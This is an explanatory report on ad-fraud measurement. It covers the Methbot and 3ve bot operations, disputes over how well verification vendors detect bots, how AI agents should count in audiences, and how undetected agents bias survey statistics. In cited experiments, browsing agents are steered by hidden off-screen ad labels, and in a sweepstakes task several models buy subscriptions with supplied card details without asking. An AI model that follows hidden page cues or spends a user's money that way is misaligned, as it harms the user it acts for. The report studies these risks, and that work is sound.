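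These figures come from companies with different interests. DoubleVerify benefits from a low rate among its customers and a high one among everyone else. A company looking for new customers benefits from a large total, and Fraud Blocker, another vendor, hosted Juniper's 2023 paper. White Ops also had a product to sell when its chief executive, Michael Tiffany, dismissed rival companies' higher estimates in 2014, telling AdExchanger, "They're just marketing their products." These interests don't make any of the figures wrong, but they are a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on a seller's own detector.

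### Methbot and 3ve

Criminal cases provide some evidence, because prosecutors have to document payments. White Ops exposed a bot operation called Methbot in December 2016. The operators rented servers in data centres and registered the servers' IP addresses so that they looked like home connections. They offered ad space under the names of well-known publishers, and their bots loaded the video ads on counterfeit pages. This defeated checks for data centres and checks on the site's name. Ads.txt, which addresses the misuse of publishers' names, came out five months later.

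White Ops estimated from the number of fake views and typical video ad prices that Methbot was making $3 million to $5 million a day. The federal indictment, unsealed in November 2018, put the total that businesses had paid at more than $7 million over about two years. At White Ops' rate, Methbot would have made that in less than three days. The indictment may include only the payments that investigators could trace, while the estimate may include views that advertisers never paid for. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the number of bot views multiplied by a market price as the amount of money stolen.

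Google and White Ops identified the second operation, 3ve, in 2017 and referred it to law enforcement. It used infected home computers as well as data centres. According to White Ops and the ANA, it infected millions of devices and controlled more than a million at any one time. Its operators took over groups of IP addresses and stopped detection code from running properly. Advertising platforms, security companies and government agencies worked together to shut it down in late 2018. According to the same indictment, businesses paid 3ve more than $29 million.

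A US jury convicted Methbot's leader, Aleksandr Zhukov, in 2021, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. DoubleVerify (2025), which supplied evidence and testimony, calls this one of the only convictions of a digital ad fraudster.

The two operations took at least $36 million over about four years, or about 0.5% of the worldwide advertiser losses that White Ops estimated for 2017 alone. Either most ad fraud never reaches a court or the worldwide estimates are too high, and these cases aren't enough to tell which. But they show that a well-designed operation could run for two years or more while the industry's filters were in use.

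### Testing detectors with known bots

A vendor calculates its invalid-traffic rate by dividing the bots it found by the impressions it judged. The rate falls when there are fewer bots, but also when bots get better at hiding, and someone who sees only the rate can't tell which happened. A tester can measure the detector's sensitivity, the share of bots it catches, by sending it known bots. If the vendor flags 60 out of 100, the sensitivity is 60%. The vendor can't calculate this from ordinary traffic because it doesn't know how many bots it missed.

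The consultant Shailin Dhar tested several vendors' bot detection in 2016. He bought a website, filled it with stolen content, installed the vendors' code and paid a supplier to send bots. One of the best-known vendors caught only 14% of them, according to an account in Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*. Dhar reported that Integral Ad Science (IAS), another large vendor, caught 17%. When he told the supplier, it replied that IAS usually caught around 5%. Dhar relied on the supplier to send only bots. If some of the visitors were real people, the vendors caught a larger share of the bots than these figures suggest.

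Adalytics avoided that uncertainty in its own study of March 2025 by using the records of three web crawlers, which together covered more than seven years and over two million websites. None of the crawlers was trying to earn ad money:

- HTTP Archive visits popular sites every month to study how people build web pages. It runs from Google's data centres and identifies itself with the code "PTST", which has been on the industry's bot list since 2013.
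- URLScan.io opens web pages to check whether they are dangerous. It normally presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, since a malicious page might otherwise hide from it.
- An unnamed company crawls about seven million sites a month. It also presents itself as an ordinary browser, and sometimes connects through home IP addresses.

The crawlers had saved the code each page sent them, including any ads. Adalytics found ads from thousands of brands and public bodies, among them Procter & Gamble, the US Navy and the federal health-insurance site healthcare.gov. Many of these ads had gone to HTTP Archive's crawler, which any company with the bot list could have recognised.

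The saved code also contained verdicts from an IAS tool that some publishers use to check whether the visitor behind each request is invalid traffic. These verdicts are visible in the browser. In the sample of visits by URLScan's undeclared bot, taken from more than 1,200 sites between 2019 and 2024, the tool labelled the bot as human 77% of the time. It mislabelled HTTP Archive's self-declared bot 17% of the time between 2022 and 2024 according to the study's summary, or 16% according to its detailed results. In these samples, the tool therefore detected about 23% of the undeclared bot's visits and 83 or 84% of the declared bot's.

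The individual verdicts were inconsistent. During one URLScan visit to a Swiss news site, the tool returned 57 verdicts on the same visitor, 40 "bot" and 17 "human". HTTP Archive's crawler visited the *Washington Post* every month from January 2022 to August 2024, and the tool classified the crawler as human in 22 of those 32 months. In other cases the tool detected the bot but an ad loaded anyway.

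Adalytics made no claim about how common such ads are, how much money they cost or which company was at fault. A chain of companies delivers each ad, and one of them may ignore a correct warning from another.

All the visitors in the test were bots, so it can't show how often the tool mistakes people for bots. A tool that labelled every visitor a bot would have scored 100%. The 77% figure also can't be applied to criminal botnets. Fraudsters probably try harder than URLScan to avoid detection, but vendors also have more reason to study fraudsters than a harmless security scanner. And because the test pools samples from several years, a recent improvement in the tool would barely affect the result.

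### Why the tool missed declared bots

AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* collected possible explanations from people in the industry. One is that a vendor advising a buyer might never see "PTST", because the industry's technical rules recommend but do not require that an exchange include the visitor's user agent when it offers an ad space for sale. This could explain why some advertisers' filters failed, but it is a poor explanation for the IAS results, because the publisher tool runs on the page itself and a browser normally sends its user agent with every request.

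Another possible explanation is sampling. A former IAS employee said the company ran its detection code on only half of impressions. If the tool labelled every unchecked visitor human, it would have labelled at least half of the declared bots human, even if it caught every bot it checked. It actually labelled only 16 or 17% of them human, so this kind of sampling can't explain that result. Sampling could explain only part of the URLScan result, because the tool would have caught 23 of every 100 bots while checking 50, missing more than half of those it checked.

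Some sources suggested that vendors let known bots through to train their models, or feared blocking people who use a VPN, which routes their browsing through a data centre. Neither reason fits well for a crawler that has identified itself for years and never shares an address with a VPN. A bot-detection specialist gave AdExchanger a simpler explanation, saying "This was a detection failure." Outdated address tables may account for some errors. In one case, a bot in an Australian data centre received a Hershey's ad aimed at Wilmington, Delaware, nearly three years after its address had last belonged to a US location.

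### DoubleVerify's reply

IAS called the study's methods flawed. DoubleVerify published a much longer reply in April 2025, arguing mainly that loading an ad for a bot doesn't mean charging for it. The MRC leaves blocking in advance optional, so an ad loaded for a bot is not evidence of a breach.

Google similarly told AdExchanger, for its article *Adalytics: The Ad Industry's Bot Problem Is Worse Than We Thought*, that it sometimes lets an ad load on purpose to avoid alerting fraudsters. But that reason doesn't apply to bots that identify themselves, because blocking them reveals no secret.

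DoubleVerify also reviewed the study's 115 examples involving suspected bots. It found no sign of its own measurement code in 62 of them. It matched 43 to its records and said it had marked the impressions as invalid in every one. The other ten were too old for it to have kept the data. It pointed out that over 90% of the examples came from URLScan, which does not declare itself as a bot, although Adalytics had described its study as the largest analysis of declared bot traffic in advertising.

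The code of some ads, including the US Navy's, contained the phrase "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance", which Adalytics took as a sign that the advertiser may have been paying DoubleVerify to avoid bots. DoubleVerify also objected that the phrase belongs to the buying platform, and that in at least one case the advertiser had not switched the service on.

These are good objections to parts of the study. Adalytics' examples do not establish that DoubleVerify missed the bots, and the phrase in the code does not establish what an advertiser paid for. But DoubleVerify's claims that it got 43 out of 43 verdicts right and that it detects 100% of known bots after delivery both rest on its own records. One publisher tested DoubleVerify's tool for publishers and told AdExchanger that the tool had labelled URLScan as human 21% of the time. That result and the 100% claim could both be true, since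 a later check can catch what an instant verdict misses. DoubleVerify's reply does not address the 77% and 17% figures, which concern a competitor's tool.

It is still unclear whether advertisers are billed for ads sent to known bots. Adalytics said that some advertisers' records and invoices showed charges for ads sent to declared bots, but it did not publish those records. DoubleVerify removes invalid impressions from the counts it gives its customers, but the buying platform sends the bill, so someone has to make sure the bill reflects the correction. One buyer told AdExchanger they weren't sure how accurate those corrections were. To settle the question, an auditor would have to trace a set of known bot impressions to the final invoices.

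Even with refunds, it would be unclear whether the filters that advertisers buy in advance are worth the money. Some advertisers spend millions of dollars a year on these filters, paying a small fee per thousand impressions. DoubleVerify says its filter cuts declared bots from below 1% of impressions to below 0.03%. Several of AdExchanger's sources suspected that such products mostly block websites with a bad record instead of judging each visitor, and a list of bad websites costs only a few thousand dollars.

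Some publishers showed that blocking declared bots is possible. When Adalytics set a browser to identify itself as HTTP Archive's crawler, Reuters, the *Wall Street Journal* and several sites run by the Arena Group blocked the page or its ads. The Arena Group said it withholds ads from roughly 40% of its traffic.

### What followed

On the day the study came out, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Department of Justice to investigate whether verification vendors had failed to deliver services that the government paid for. He also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look into possible false advertising. Warner had written to the FTC about ad fraud twice before, in 2016 with Senator Chuck Schumer and in 2018, when he raised the possibility of "willful blindness" among the industry's large companies.

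PPC Land reported that the dispute between DoubleVerify and Adalytics went to court. Separately, in October 2025, the MRC barred verification vendors from using the term "brand safety" for tools that do not examine the images, video and sound on a page. That rule concerns the content next to an ad, not whether the visitor is a person.

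## Does an AI agent browsing for a person count as an audience?

Under current rules, accredited measurers exclude an AI agent's visits from the audience count because the agent is a program, even if someone sent it to the page and is waiting for the answer. This rule did little harm when hardly any bots had a particular person behind them, but delegated agents make it harder to defend. If someone asks an agent for running shoes under $100, and the agent clicks on a shoe company's ad, checks the price and orders a pair, the company's measurer discards the click as invalid even though it led to a sale.

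### Automated, declared, delegated

Older rules could treat three questions about a visitor as one: whether it is automated, whether it declares itself, and whether it is acting for a person. "A person" here means a prospective reader or customer who wants what is on the page, since a fraudster's bot also acts for somebody.

| Visitor | Automated? | Declares itself? | Acting for a prospective reader or customer? |
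|---|---|---|---|
| Search crawler | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shopping agent | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Undeclared scraper | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Click-fraud bot | Yes | No | No |

A search crawler such as Googlebot reads pages to build an index that anyone can search later. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User opens a page because someone has just asked ChatGPT a question, and it identifies itself. An agent that drives a person's own browser often doesn't. According to Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*, visits from the newest AI browsers, such as OpenAI's Atlas, look the same as human visits in a site's logs and often come from the user's own IP address. Scrapers can also hide. Cloudflare found that the AI search company Perplexity ran an undeclared crawler alongside its declared one. The undeclared crawler identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and made 3 to 6 million requests a day, according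 to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab opens bot management guidance for public comment* (2026).

The scraper and the click-fraud bot get almost the same answers. They differ in intent, since the scraper's operator wants the text on the page and the fraudster wants the money for the click, but Tuzhilin had found that a log file does not record intent. The MRC rules only on whether traffic is valid. *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that the MRC does not use the word "fraud" because it implies an intent that nobody can always discern. The difference in intent hardly matters for an audience count, since neither bot belongs in it.

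Verification vendors currently sort agents by only the first two questions. In *Seeing Beyond the Headlines*, written for HUMAN Security, Azad and Waters (2026) explained that the company classifies declared automation, including every major provider's agents, as general invalid traffic, and undeclared automation as sophisticated invalid traffic. If a shopper asks ChatGPT to look up a shoe, the visit therefore goes in the same category as Googlebot's. If another shopper uses a browser agent that doesn't declare itself, the visit is grouped with botnet traffic if the vendor detects the automation and counted as human otherwise.

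The companies that build agents disagree about the third question too. Many websites have a robots.txt file, which lists pages the owner doesn't want bots to visit. Google says in its documentation that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, because a person asked for the page. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, for the same reason. Anthropic says all of its bots obey the file, including the one that fetches pages for users. PPC Land's *IAB Australia forces every crawler into one of four verdicts* (2026) reported this comparison, which comes from IAB Australia's guidance.

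### The alarm at Salon

In autumn 2025, soon after OpenAI released Atlas, a "mid-sized" advertising buyer stopped all its spending on the news site Salon. The buyer had received an IAS report warning of invalid traffic. Justin Wohl, Salon's former chief revenue officer, who still worked for the site on contract, told Digiday that the cause was a spike in visits from AI agents. Wohl called the decision "super reactive". He said that plenty of Salon's visitors were human and that the buyer could have looked for a way to avoid paying for the others.

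IAS told Digiday that it reports declared agents as general invalid traffic, not fraud, so advertisers do not pay for them. If those deductions reached the buyer's bill, the declared agents had cost it nothing, and by leaving it gave up only human readers. The buyer may still have had a reason to leave, because a site that attracts many declared bots may also attract undeclared ones that the vendor misses. At the time, neither IAS nor DoubleVerify separated agents from the rest of general invalid traffic, so a buyer who saw the total rise could not tell whether readers' assistants, training crawlers or crude older bots were responsible.

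Only the seller's side is public. Digiday does not name the buyer or give the size of the spike, and Wohl may have been wrong about its cause. By June 2026, automated requests made up 57.5% of web-page requests on Cloudflare's network, according to figures in the Australian guidance. But about 52% of AI crawlers' requests were for training models, and only about 2.6% were live fetches for a person. If Salon's traffic was similar, most of its AI visitors were collecting training data. These figures probably miss many agents that run in people's own browsers, so the share of visits made for a person may be higher.

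Other publishers had seen less of a problem. Paul Bannister, chief revenue officer of the ad-management company Raptive, told Digiday that his company had looked hard for this traffic and had not found enough to worry about. "I think it's more fear right now than reality," he said. Azad and Waters wrote in February 2026 that agents were not yet a main driver of abuse compared with established kinds of fraud. A publisher can still lose a customer over agents, because buyers react to the alarm even when few agents are behind it.

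### How agents treat ads

Excluding agents from an advertising audience would be easy to justify if they ignored ads. Stöckl and Nitu tested whether they do, using a hotel-booking site they had built (*Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, 2025). The site had a banner advertising one hotel, a sponsored listing for another, and a grid of ordinary listings. They gave agents ten requests, such as "Book me the cheapest romantic holiday", and ran each request ten times. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) ran through Browser Use, an open-source program that passes the page's underlying code to the model. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works from screenshots, did the same tasks. Stöckl and Nitu then replaced the text banner with a picture that had a clickable button on top, and ran the three Browser Use models again.

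Clicks in 100 runs:

| Agent | Text banner | Sponsored listing | Picture banner | Sponsored listing, with picture banner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| Operator | 47 | 20 | not tested | not tested |

Most of these clicks led to bookings. GPT-4o completed 56 bookings from its 59 clicks on the text banner, and Claude completed 51. Two models clicked less on the picture banner than on the text banner, while Gemini clicked more. Claude's clicks fell by more than half, but a report based on clicks would have missed the banner's influence in another 24 runs, where Claude chose the advertised hotel from the ordinary listings and cited the banner's content as a reason.

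These totals do not show how many bookings the ads caused. Stöckl and Nitu had no ad-free version of the site and no human participants for comparison, and the hotel in the banner may have suited people who wanted a romantic trip. They got better evidence by adding the Valentine's keyword to the sponsored listing's picture for two requests about Valentine's Day. Claude had never booked that hotel in 20 runs but booked it in 8 after the change. Operator went from 0 bookings to 12, GPT-4o from 1 to 3, and Gemini from 0 to 2. Price still mattered more than advertising. When the request was for something cheap, the agents chose the same €139-a-night hotel in 90 to 100% of runs.

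In a follow-up experiment, agents completely ignored some ads until someone changed the code. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, copied the website of an Austrian newspaper, the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, and gave agents tasks such as taking out a subscription. Banners down the sides of the page advertised subscriptions, but no agent clicked on them. The agents used the "Subscribe" link at the top or a strip at the bottom. With the strip removed, every agent used the top link in all ten runs.

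Nitu and colleagues then drew a button on the banners as part of the image, and still got no clicks. When they put a real button in the page's code, Claude and GPT-4o each clicked a banner in 7 of 10 runs, and Gemini in 5. When they instead added a text label positioned off the screen, where a human visitor would not see it, Claude clicked in 9 runs and the other two in all 10. Operator, which processes the page as an image, ignored the banners even when they had a real button.

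A person would have noticed no difference between the pages with and without the off-screen label, yet agents went from never clicking the ad to clicking it nearly every time. Clicks like these depend on the ad's code and are very weak evidence that it appealed to anyone. Nitu and colleagues recommend such labels to advertisers who want to reach agents, but a website that earns money per click could also use them to collect clicks from every agent that visits. Viewability also loses its meaning, since an agent that reads the code can read an off-screen ad and ignore one in the middle of the screen.

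Agents' responses to ads can still cost people real money. One request was to find and enter any sweepstakes on the site. The only one was part of an ad that offered 20% off subscriptions and a chance to win a trip to the Italian resort of Jesolo. GPT-4o and Claude bought a subscription in all ten runs and Gemini in seven, using the made-up card details they had been given. Operator was built to ask the user before it pays for anything. These models are now well out of date, and newer ones may be more careful or respond to different cues. The exact rates therefore matter less than how much they varied between models and page designs.

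### What the 15% of clicks leaves open

Some agents click on ads that seem to help with their task, so delegated agents plausibly made some of the clicks in DoubleVerify's study, which attributed 15% of clicks in unprotected campaigns to AI bots. In some individual studies, bots made ten times as many clicks as people. But the finding also covers scrapers and other bots, and DoubleVerify sells protection against such clicks. PPC Land reported that the company's laboratory came across them while testing DV AI Verification, a product it launched in late 2025.

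Azad and Waters had objected to this kind of headline figure a few months earlier. They wrote that invalid click rates vary widely between advertisers and channels, and that much of the automated clicking has historically come from known crawlers and ad-checking scanners. Their company also sells click protection, so it gains little by playing down the problem, but it does gain from casting doubt on a competitor's numbers.

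### What the standard setters have said

The MRC's July 2026 guidance lists "agentic validity" among the grey areas of invalid traffic, and describes it as distinguishing "human-involved" exposure to ads through an agent. Under this wording, some agent visits could count, but the guidance does not specify how involved the human must be. Someone who watches an agent scroll through a page has at least a chance to see the ads, but someone who asks for a summary and leaves the screen does not.

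The same list includes what the Media Rating Council (MRC) calls "publisher collateral damage". The memo by Ivie and colleagues that amended the MRC's 2020 standard requires vendors that look for sophisticated traffic to report a rate for each site. A respectable news site can now get a bad rate through no fault of its own if AI companies scrape it heavily, much as Wohl said had happened at Salon.

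In July the MRC expected to complete its AI standards in phases during 2026 and early 2027. On November 10, 2026, it announced a later timetable, with a first draft for public comment in the first quarter of 2027 and a second by the middle of the year. Rijo reported that it gave no reason. The standards' topics include "invalid traffic and validity" and the measurement of ads inside AI chatbots. Until the new standards are complete, the amended 2020 standard applies.

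On May 27, 2026, the IAB Tech Lab published draft guidance on managing AI bots and crawlers, and took comments until late June. It sets out for executives without a technical background the costs and drawbacks of each approach, from open access to strict blocking. It does not recommend which bots to admit, and Hillary Slattery, a senior director at the Tech Lab, said "Hell no" when asked whether it did, according to AdExchanger's *How Much Are Bots Costing You?*.

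Slattery warned against blocking everything. A site that does so shuts out the crawlers that read its ads.txt file, and buyers who cannot check which sellers are authorised stop bidding. News publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost 7 to 23% of their weekly traffic, according to research cited by PPC Land, and the fall also appeared in data on human browsing.

The Australian guidance builds on the Tech Lab's and does give recommendations. It sorts bots into five groups by the job they do, with live agents in their own group. It recommends that publishers restrict these agents on pages that carry ads, and that companies with something to sell let them read product pages. Cloudflare made a similar choice when it began sorting AI bots into search, training and agents. Since September 15, 2026, it has by default blocked training bots and agents from pages with ads on websites new to its network.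 In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker explained for Cloudflare that an ad is a sign that the website's owner "meant for a person to land there and see it".

### Count them, exclude them or report them separately

A delegated agent's visit is a different unit from a person's visit, although a measurer could count it as human because a real person with real money may be behind it. The Australian guidance points out that a person shopping for shoes might look at five websites, while an agent might go through hundreds. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 shoe shoppers visit five sites each, and the other ten send agents that visit 200 sites each. The people make 4,950 visits and the agents 2,000, so one per cent of the shoppers would account for 29% of the apparent audience.

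A website also cannot check whether an agent is acting for a person. It receives only the page request, while the instruction behind it stays with the person and the company that runs the agent. Cryptographic proof of an agent's identity shows only which company operates it. If agents' visits earned advertising money, a website owner could make money by sending agents to the site with plausible tasks, as earlier owners did by clicking on their own ads.

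Excluding agents spares advertisers from paying for these visits and fits what most of them think they are buying. But a measurer can reliably exclude only the agents that declare themselves. Agents that pass as human are still counted, so a publisher looks worse if its visitors use declared agents than if they use undetected ones. Blocking makes this worse. Toshit Panigrahi, chief executive of TollBit, which charges AI bots for access to publishers' content, told Digiday that blocking on its own only encourages bots to evade detection, and that the real solution is to require non-human traffic to identify itself. TollBit would gain from such a rule. Publishers also asked Congress in September 2026 to support a bill that would make AI scraping bots identify themselves, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are*.

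Removing agents from only one side of a calculation can also distort other figures. Suppose the shoe company's ad gets 850 clicks from people, who place 17 orders, and 150 from agents, which place 6. The company's analytics record all 23 orders, but its verification vendor removes the agents' clicks. The company divides 23 orders by 850 clicks and gets a conversion rate of 2.7%, although only 2.0% of people's clicks led to an order. Keeping the agents in both numbers gives 2.3%, which matches neither the people's rate nor the agents' rate of 4%.

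Separate reporting preserves both rates. A report could give one figure for visits that appear human, another for known agents, and a third for visits that could not be classified. Readers could add the three figures to get a total, but they couldn't work out the figures from the total alone. If IAS had reported this way, Salon's buyer could have checked whether the human audience had shrunk. Academic libraries may be moving in this direction. COUNTER, which sets the rules for counting online use of journals and databases, used to tell publishers not to count use by AI. It has since drafted guidelines for reporting that use, according to NISO's *COUNTER Consultation on New Guidelines for AI Usage Tracking* (2026). Even with separate reporting, the human figure would still include any agents that the measurer mistook for people.

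Even when human and automated traffic are reported separately, the figure to use depends on the purpose. An advertiser that pays to make people remember its brand should pay only for views counted as human. A publisher estimating its hosting costs needs to count every request, because a page costs about the same to send to a bot as to a reader. A shop should count an agent's order, because the shop has been paid and a person will use what was bought.

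The advertising industry has begun to classify sales by AI involvement, with a framework the IAB released on November 12, 2026. Each sale gets one of three labels (Human-Owned, AI-Assisted and AI-Executed), according to who created the interest, who made the decision and who completed the purchase, a human or AI (Rijo, 2026, *AI-shaped sales often get credited to search and direct, IAB warns*). The framework counts an agent's purchase as a real sale, even though the MRC's rules count the same agent's page views as invalid traffic. The two are compatible because sales figures measure revenue, while traffic figures are meant to measure human attention.

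Readership is a harder case. If an agent reads an article on Salon and summarizes it for its user, the article has reached a person, but the ads beside it haven't. Salon might reasonably want to know how many people it served this way, but it can't tell from its own logs, because one agent may fetch an article several times for one user, and an AI company may answer many users from a single copy. The IAB's framework has the same problem with sales, because AI companies hold much of the evidence it calls for and do not yet disclose it.

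## How far can a small share of agents shift a statistic?

How much undetected agents distort a figure depends on how much their answers differ from people's and on the contamination rate, which is the share of records that came from agents in a dataset meant to measure people.

### The contamination formula

Let e be the contamination rate, H the average answer among people and A the average answer among agents. The observed average weights each group by its share:

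observed average = (1 − e) × H + e × A

Subtracting H leaves the bias:

bias = e × (A − H)

Suppose 40% of people favour a new rule on AI, agents say yes 90% of the time, and 5% of responses come from agents. People contribute 0.95 × 40 = 38 points and agents contribute 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, so the survey shows 42.5% in favour, which is 2.5 points too high. With 5% agents, the bias on a yes-or-no question cannot exceed 5 points, and it gets close to that only if nearly all people give one answer and nearly all agents give the other.

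The number of responses does not appear in the formula, but it does affect the standard error, the typical error from random sampling, which is about 1.6 points with 1,000 responses and 0.16 points with 100,000. With 1,000 responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from 39.4% to 45.6% and includes the true 40%. With 100,000, it runs from 42.2% to 42.8% and excludes it. However many responses it collects, a survey with this 2.5-point bias can't be more accurate than a random sample of 384 people, which would have a standard error of 2.5 points.

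Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination had similar errors, though the cause was unrepresentative samples of people rather than agents. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) reports that in May 2021, a survey run through Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of vaccinated US adults by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a week overestimated it by 14 points. In India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was typically about as accurate on vaccine uptake as a random sample of two people, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023).

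### Narrow leads and rare answers

Suppose a poll of 1,500 people puts one candidate ahead by 51% to 49%, or 765 to 735. If agents add 31 responses for the trailing candidate, that candidate leads by 766 to 765, with agents giving only about 2% of the responses. If the pollster stops at 1,500 responses and each agent takes the place of one of the leader's supporters, 16 agents are enough to reverse the lead.

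Even without agents, a poll of this size is weak evidence for a two-point lead, because the standard error of the lead is about 2.6 points. In a poll of 150,000 people, chance could hardly explain the lead, but agents would still need to give only 2% of the responses to reverse it. Westwood (2025) made this kind of calculation for real election polls in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*.

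Rare answers are even easier to distort. If 1% of people have done something, but 5% of respondents are agents and they answer yes half the time, the survey estimate is 3.45%. That is more than triple the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the yes answers come from agents.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) shows how badly false answers can distort a poll. In November 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 US adults through an opt-in sample, which people can sign up for themselves. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a railroad agency that closed in 1920. Pew classed only 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated, though it may have missed subtler ones.

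Many bogus respondents also claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because that qualifies them for more surveys. Suppose a survey of 1,000 includes 50 agents who all claim to be under 30, and 150 real respondents who are under 30. Agents then make up 5% of the whole sample but 25% of the young respondents. This helps explain why, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, opt-in polls can do well on the opinions of all adults but badly on young adults or rare behaviour.

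### Estimating the share of agents

The share of records that a detector flags can differ greatly from the contamination rate. Mercer tried three screens on the same sample. Trap questions, such as the one about the space station, flagged 18% of respondents, an automated screening service flagged 48%, and matching names to voter records flagged 64%. Mercer had no direct way to tell how many bogus respondents each screen caught or how many genuine ones it threw out.

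If a detector's error rates are known, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests can turn the flagged share into an estimate of the contamination rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, go through the derivation. The correction needs the detector's specificity, which is the share of people it correctly passes, as well as its sensitivity. The flagged records include the agents it caught and the people it wrongly rejected:

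flagged rate = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

Solving for e gives the correction:

e = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 30 of 1,000 responses, or 3%. Very different numbers of agents could produce those 30 flags:

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Estimated agents | Agents flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 41 (4.1%) | 20 | 10 |
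| 99% | 20% | 105 (10.5%) | 21 | 9 |
| 97% | 50% or 20% | 0 | 0 | 30 |

With a sensitivity of 20%, lowering the assumed specificity by two points reduces the estimate from 105 agents to zero. At 96% specificity the estimate would be negative, which means the assumed error rates do not fit the data. The formula also fails if the detector flags agents and people equally often, because the denominator is then zero.

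The error rates are also estimates. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African study tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people known not to have HIV. Validating an agent detector therefore requires many responses known to come from people, as well as some known to come from agents. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* adds that the confidence interval Rogan and Gladen proposed is known to perform poorly.

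Error rates measured on one kind of agent may not hold for another. The survey company Prolific's detector caught all 125 AI-completed surveys in a test, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, but it could miss agents designed to evade it. In Adalytics' study of ad verification, the same tool detected about 83% of a declared bot's visits and 23% of an undeclared bot's. If a survey detector caught agents at those rates, wrongly flagged 1% of human responses, and flagged 3% of all responses, the true share of agents would be 2.4% at the higher detection rate and 9.1% at the lower one.

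### Bounds when nobody knows what the agents answered

Correcting an average requires A as well as an accurate contamination rate. The flagged agents provide some evidence about A, but those that escaped detection may answer differently. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, worked out what a researcher can still conclude from an upper limit on the share of bad records.

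Suppose 520 of 1,000 responses favour a rule, and at most 50 came from agents. If 50 agents all favoured it, then 470 of the 950 people did, or 49.5%. If 50 agents all opposed it, then 520 of the 950 people favoured it, or 54.7%. Apart from sampling error, the share of people in favour must lie between these two figures. In general, if Q is the observed share and λ is the highest possible contamination rate, the bounds are (Q − λ) ÷ (1 − λ) and Q ÷ (1 − λ), cut off at 0 and 100% where necessary.

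This calculation assumes that the remaining 950 people are typical of everyone the survey was meant to reach. That is reasonable if a fraudster added 50 agents from outside, but less so if 50 panel members had agents answer for them, particularly in a survey about AI, because people who use agents may have different views on it. At the extremes, all 50 of those people would have said no, leaving 470 yes answers out of 1,000, or all 50 would have said yes, making 570, so the bounds widen to 47% and 57%. Horowitz and Manski call the case with the narrower bounds contaminated sampling and the case with the wider bounds corrupted sampling.

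They applied the method to US household incomes in 1989, where the Census Bureau had filled in missing answers for up to 12.1% of households. The published figures put 51.5% of households below $30,000. Without any assumption about the missing answers, the share could have been anywhere from 39.4% to 63.6%.

The same reasoning gives a conclusion's breakdown point, which is the highest contamination rate at which the conclusion still holds. According to *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017), Horowitz and Manski gave the first formal definition, and later work extended it to any claim about a population. If a survey finds 52% in favour, the claim that at least half of people are in favour holds up to a contamination rate of 4% under contaminated sampling, but only 2% under corrupted sampling. A pollster may find it easier to argue that agents make up less than 4% of respondents than to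 estimate their exact share.

A small share of agents can shift an average of a quantity with no natural limit, such as minutes of use, more than it can shift a percentage. Suppose 95 people each use a service for 20 minutes a day and five agents each use it for 1,200. The observed average is 79 minutes, almost four times the human average. An analyst who knows only that at most five accounts are agents can bound the human average by dropping the five highest values, which gives 20 minutes, and then the five lowest instead, which gives 82. As *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, a few bad records can move an average a long way, but the average can still be bounded once the data have been collected. The median stays at 20 minutes whichever five accounts the analyst drops.

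### Why similar agents do not cancel out

Some people misread a question and say yes when they mean no, while others do the reverse, so their mistakes partly cancel. But agents built on the same model tend to err in the same direction, so adding more of them makes their average steadier without bringing it closer to the human average.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

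A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

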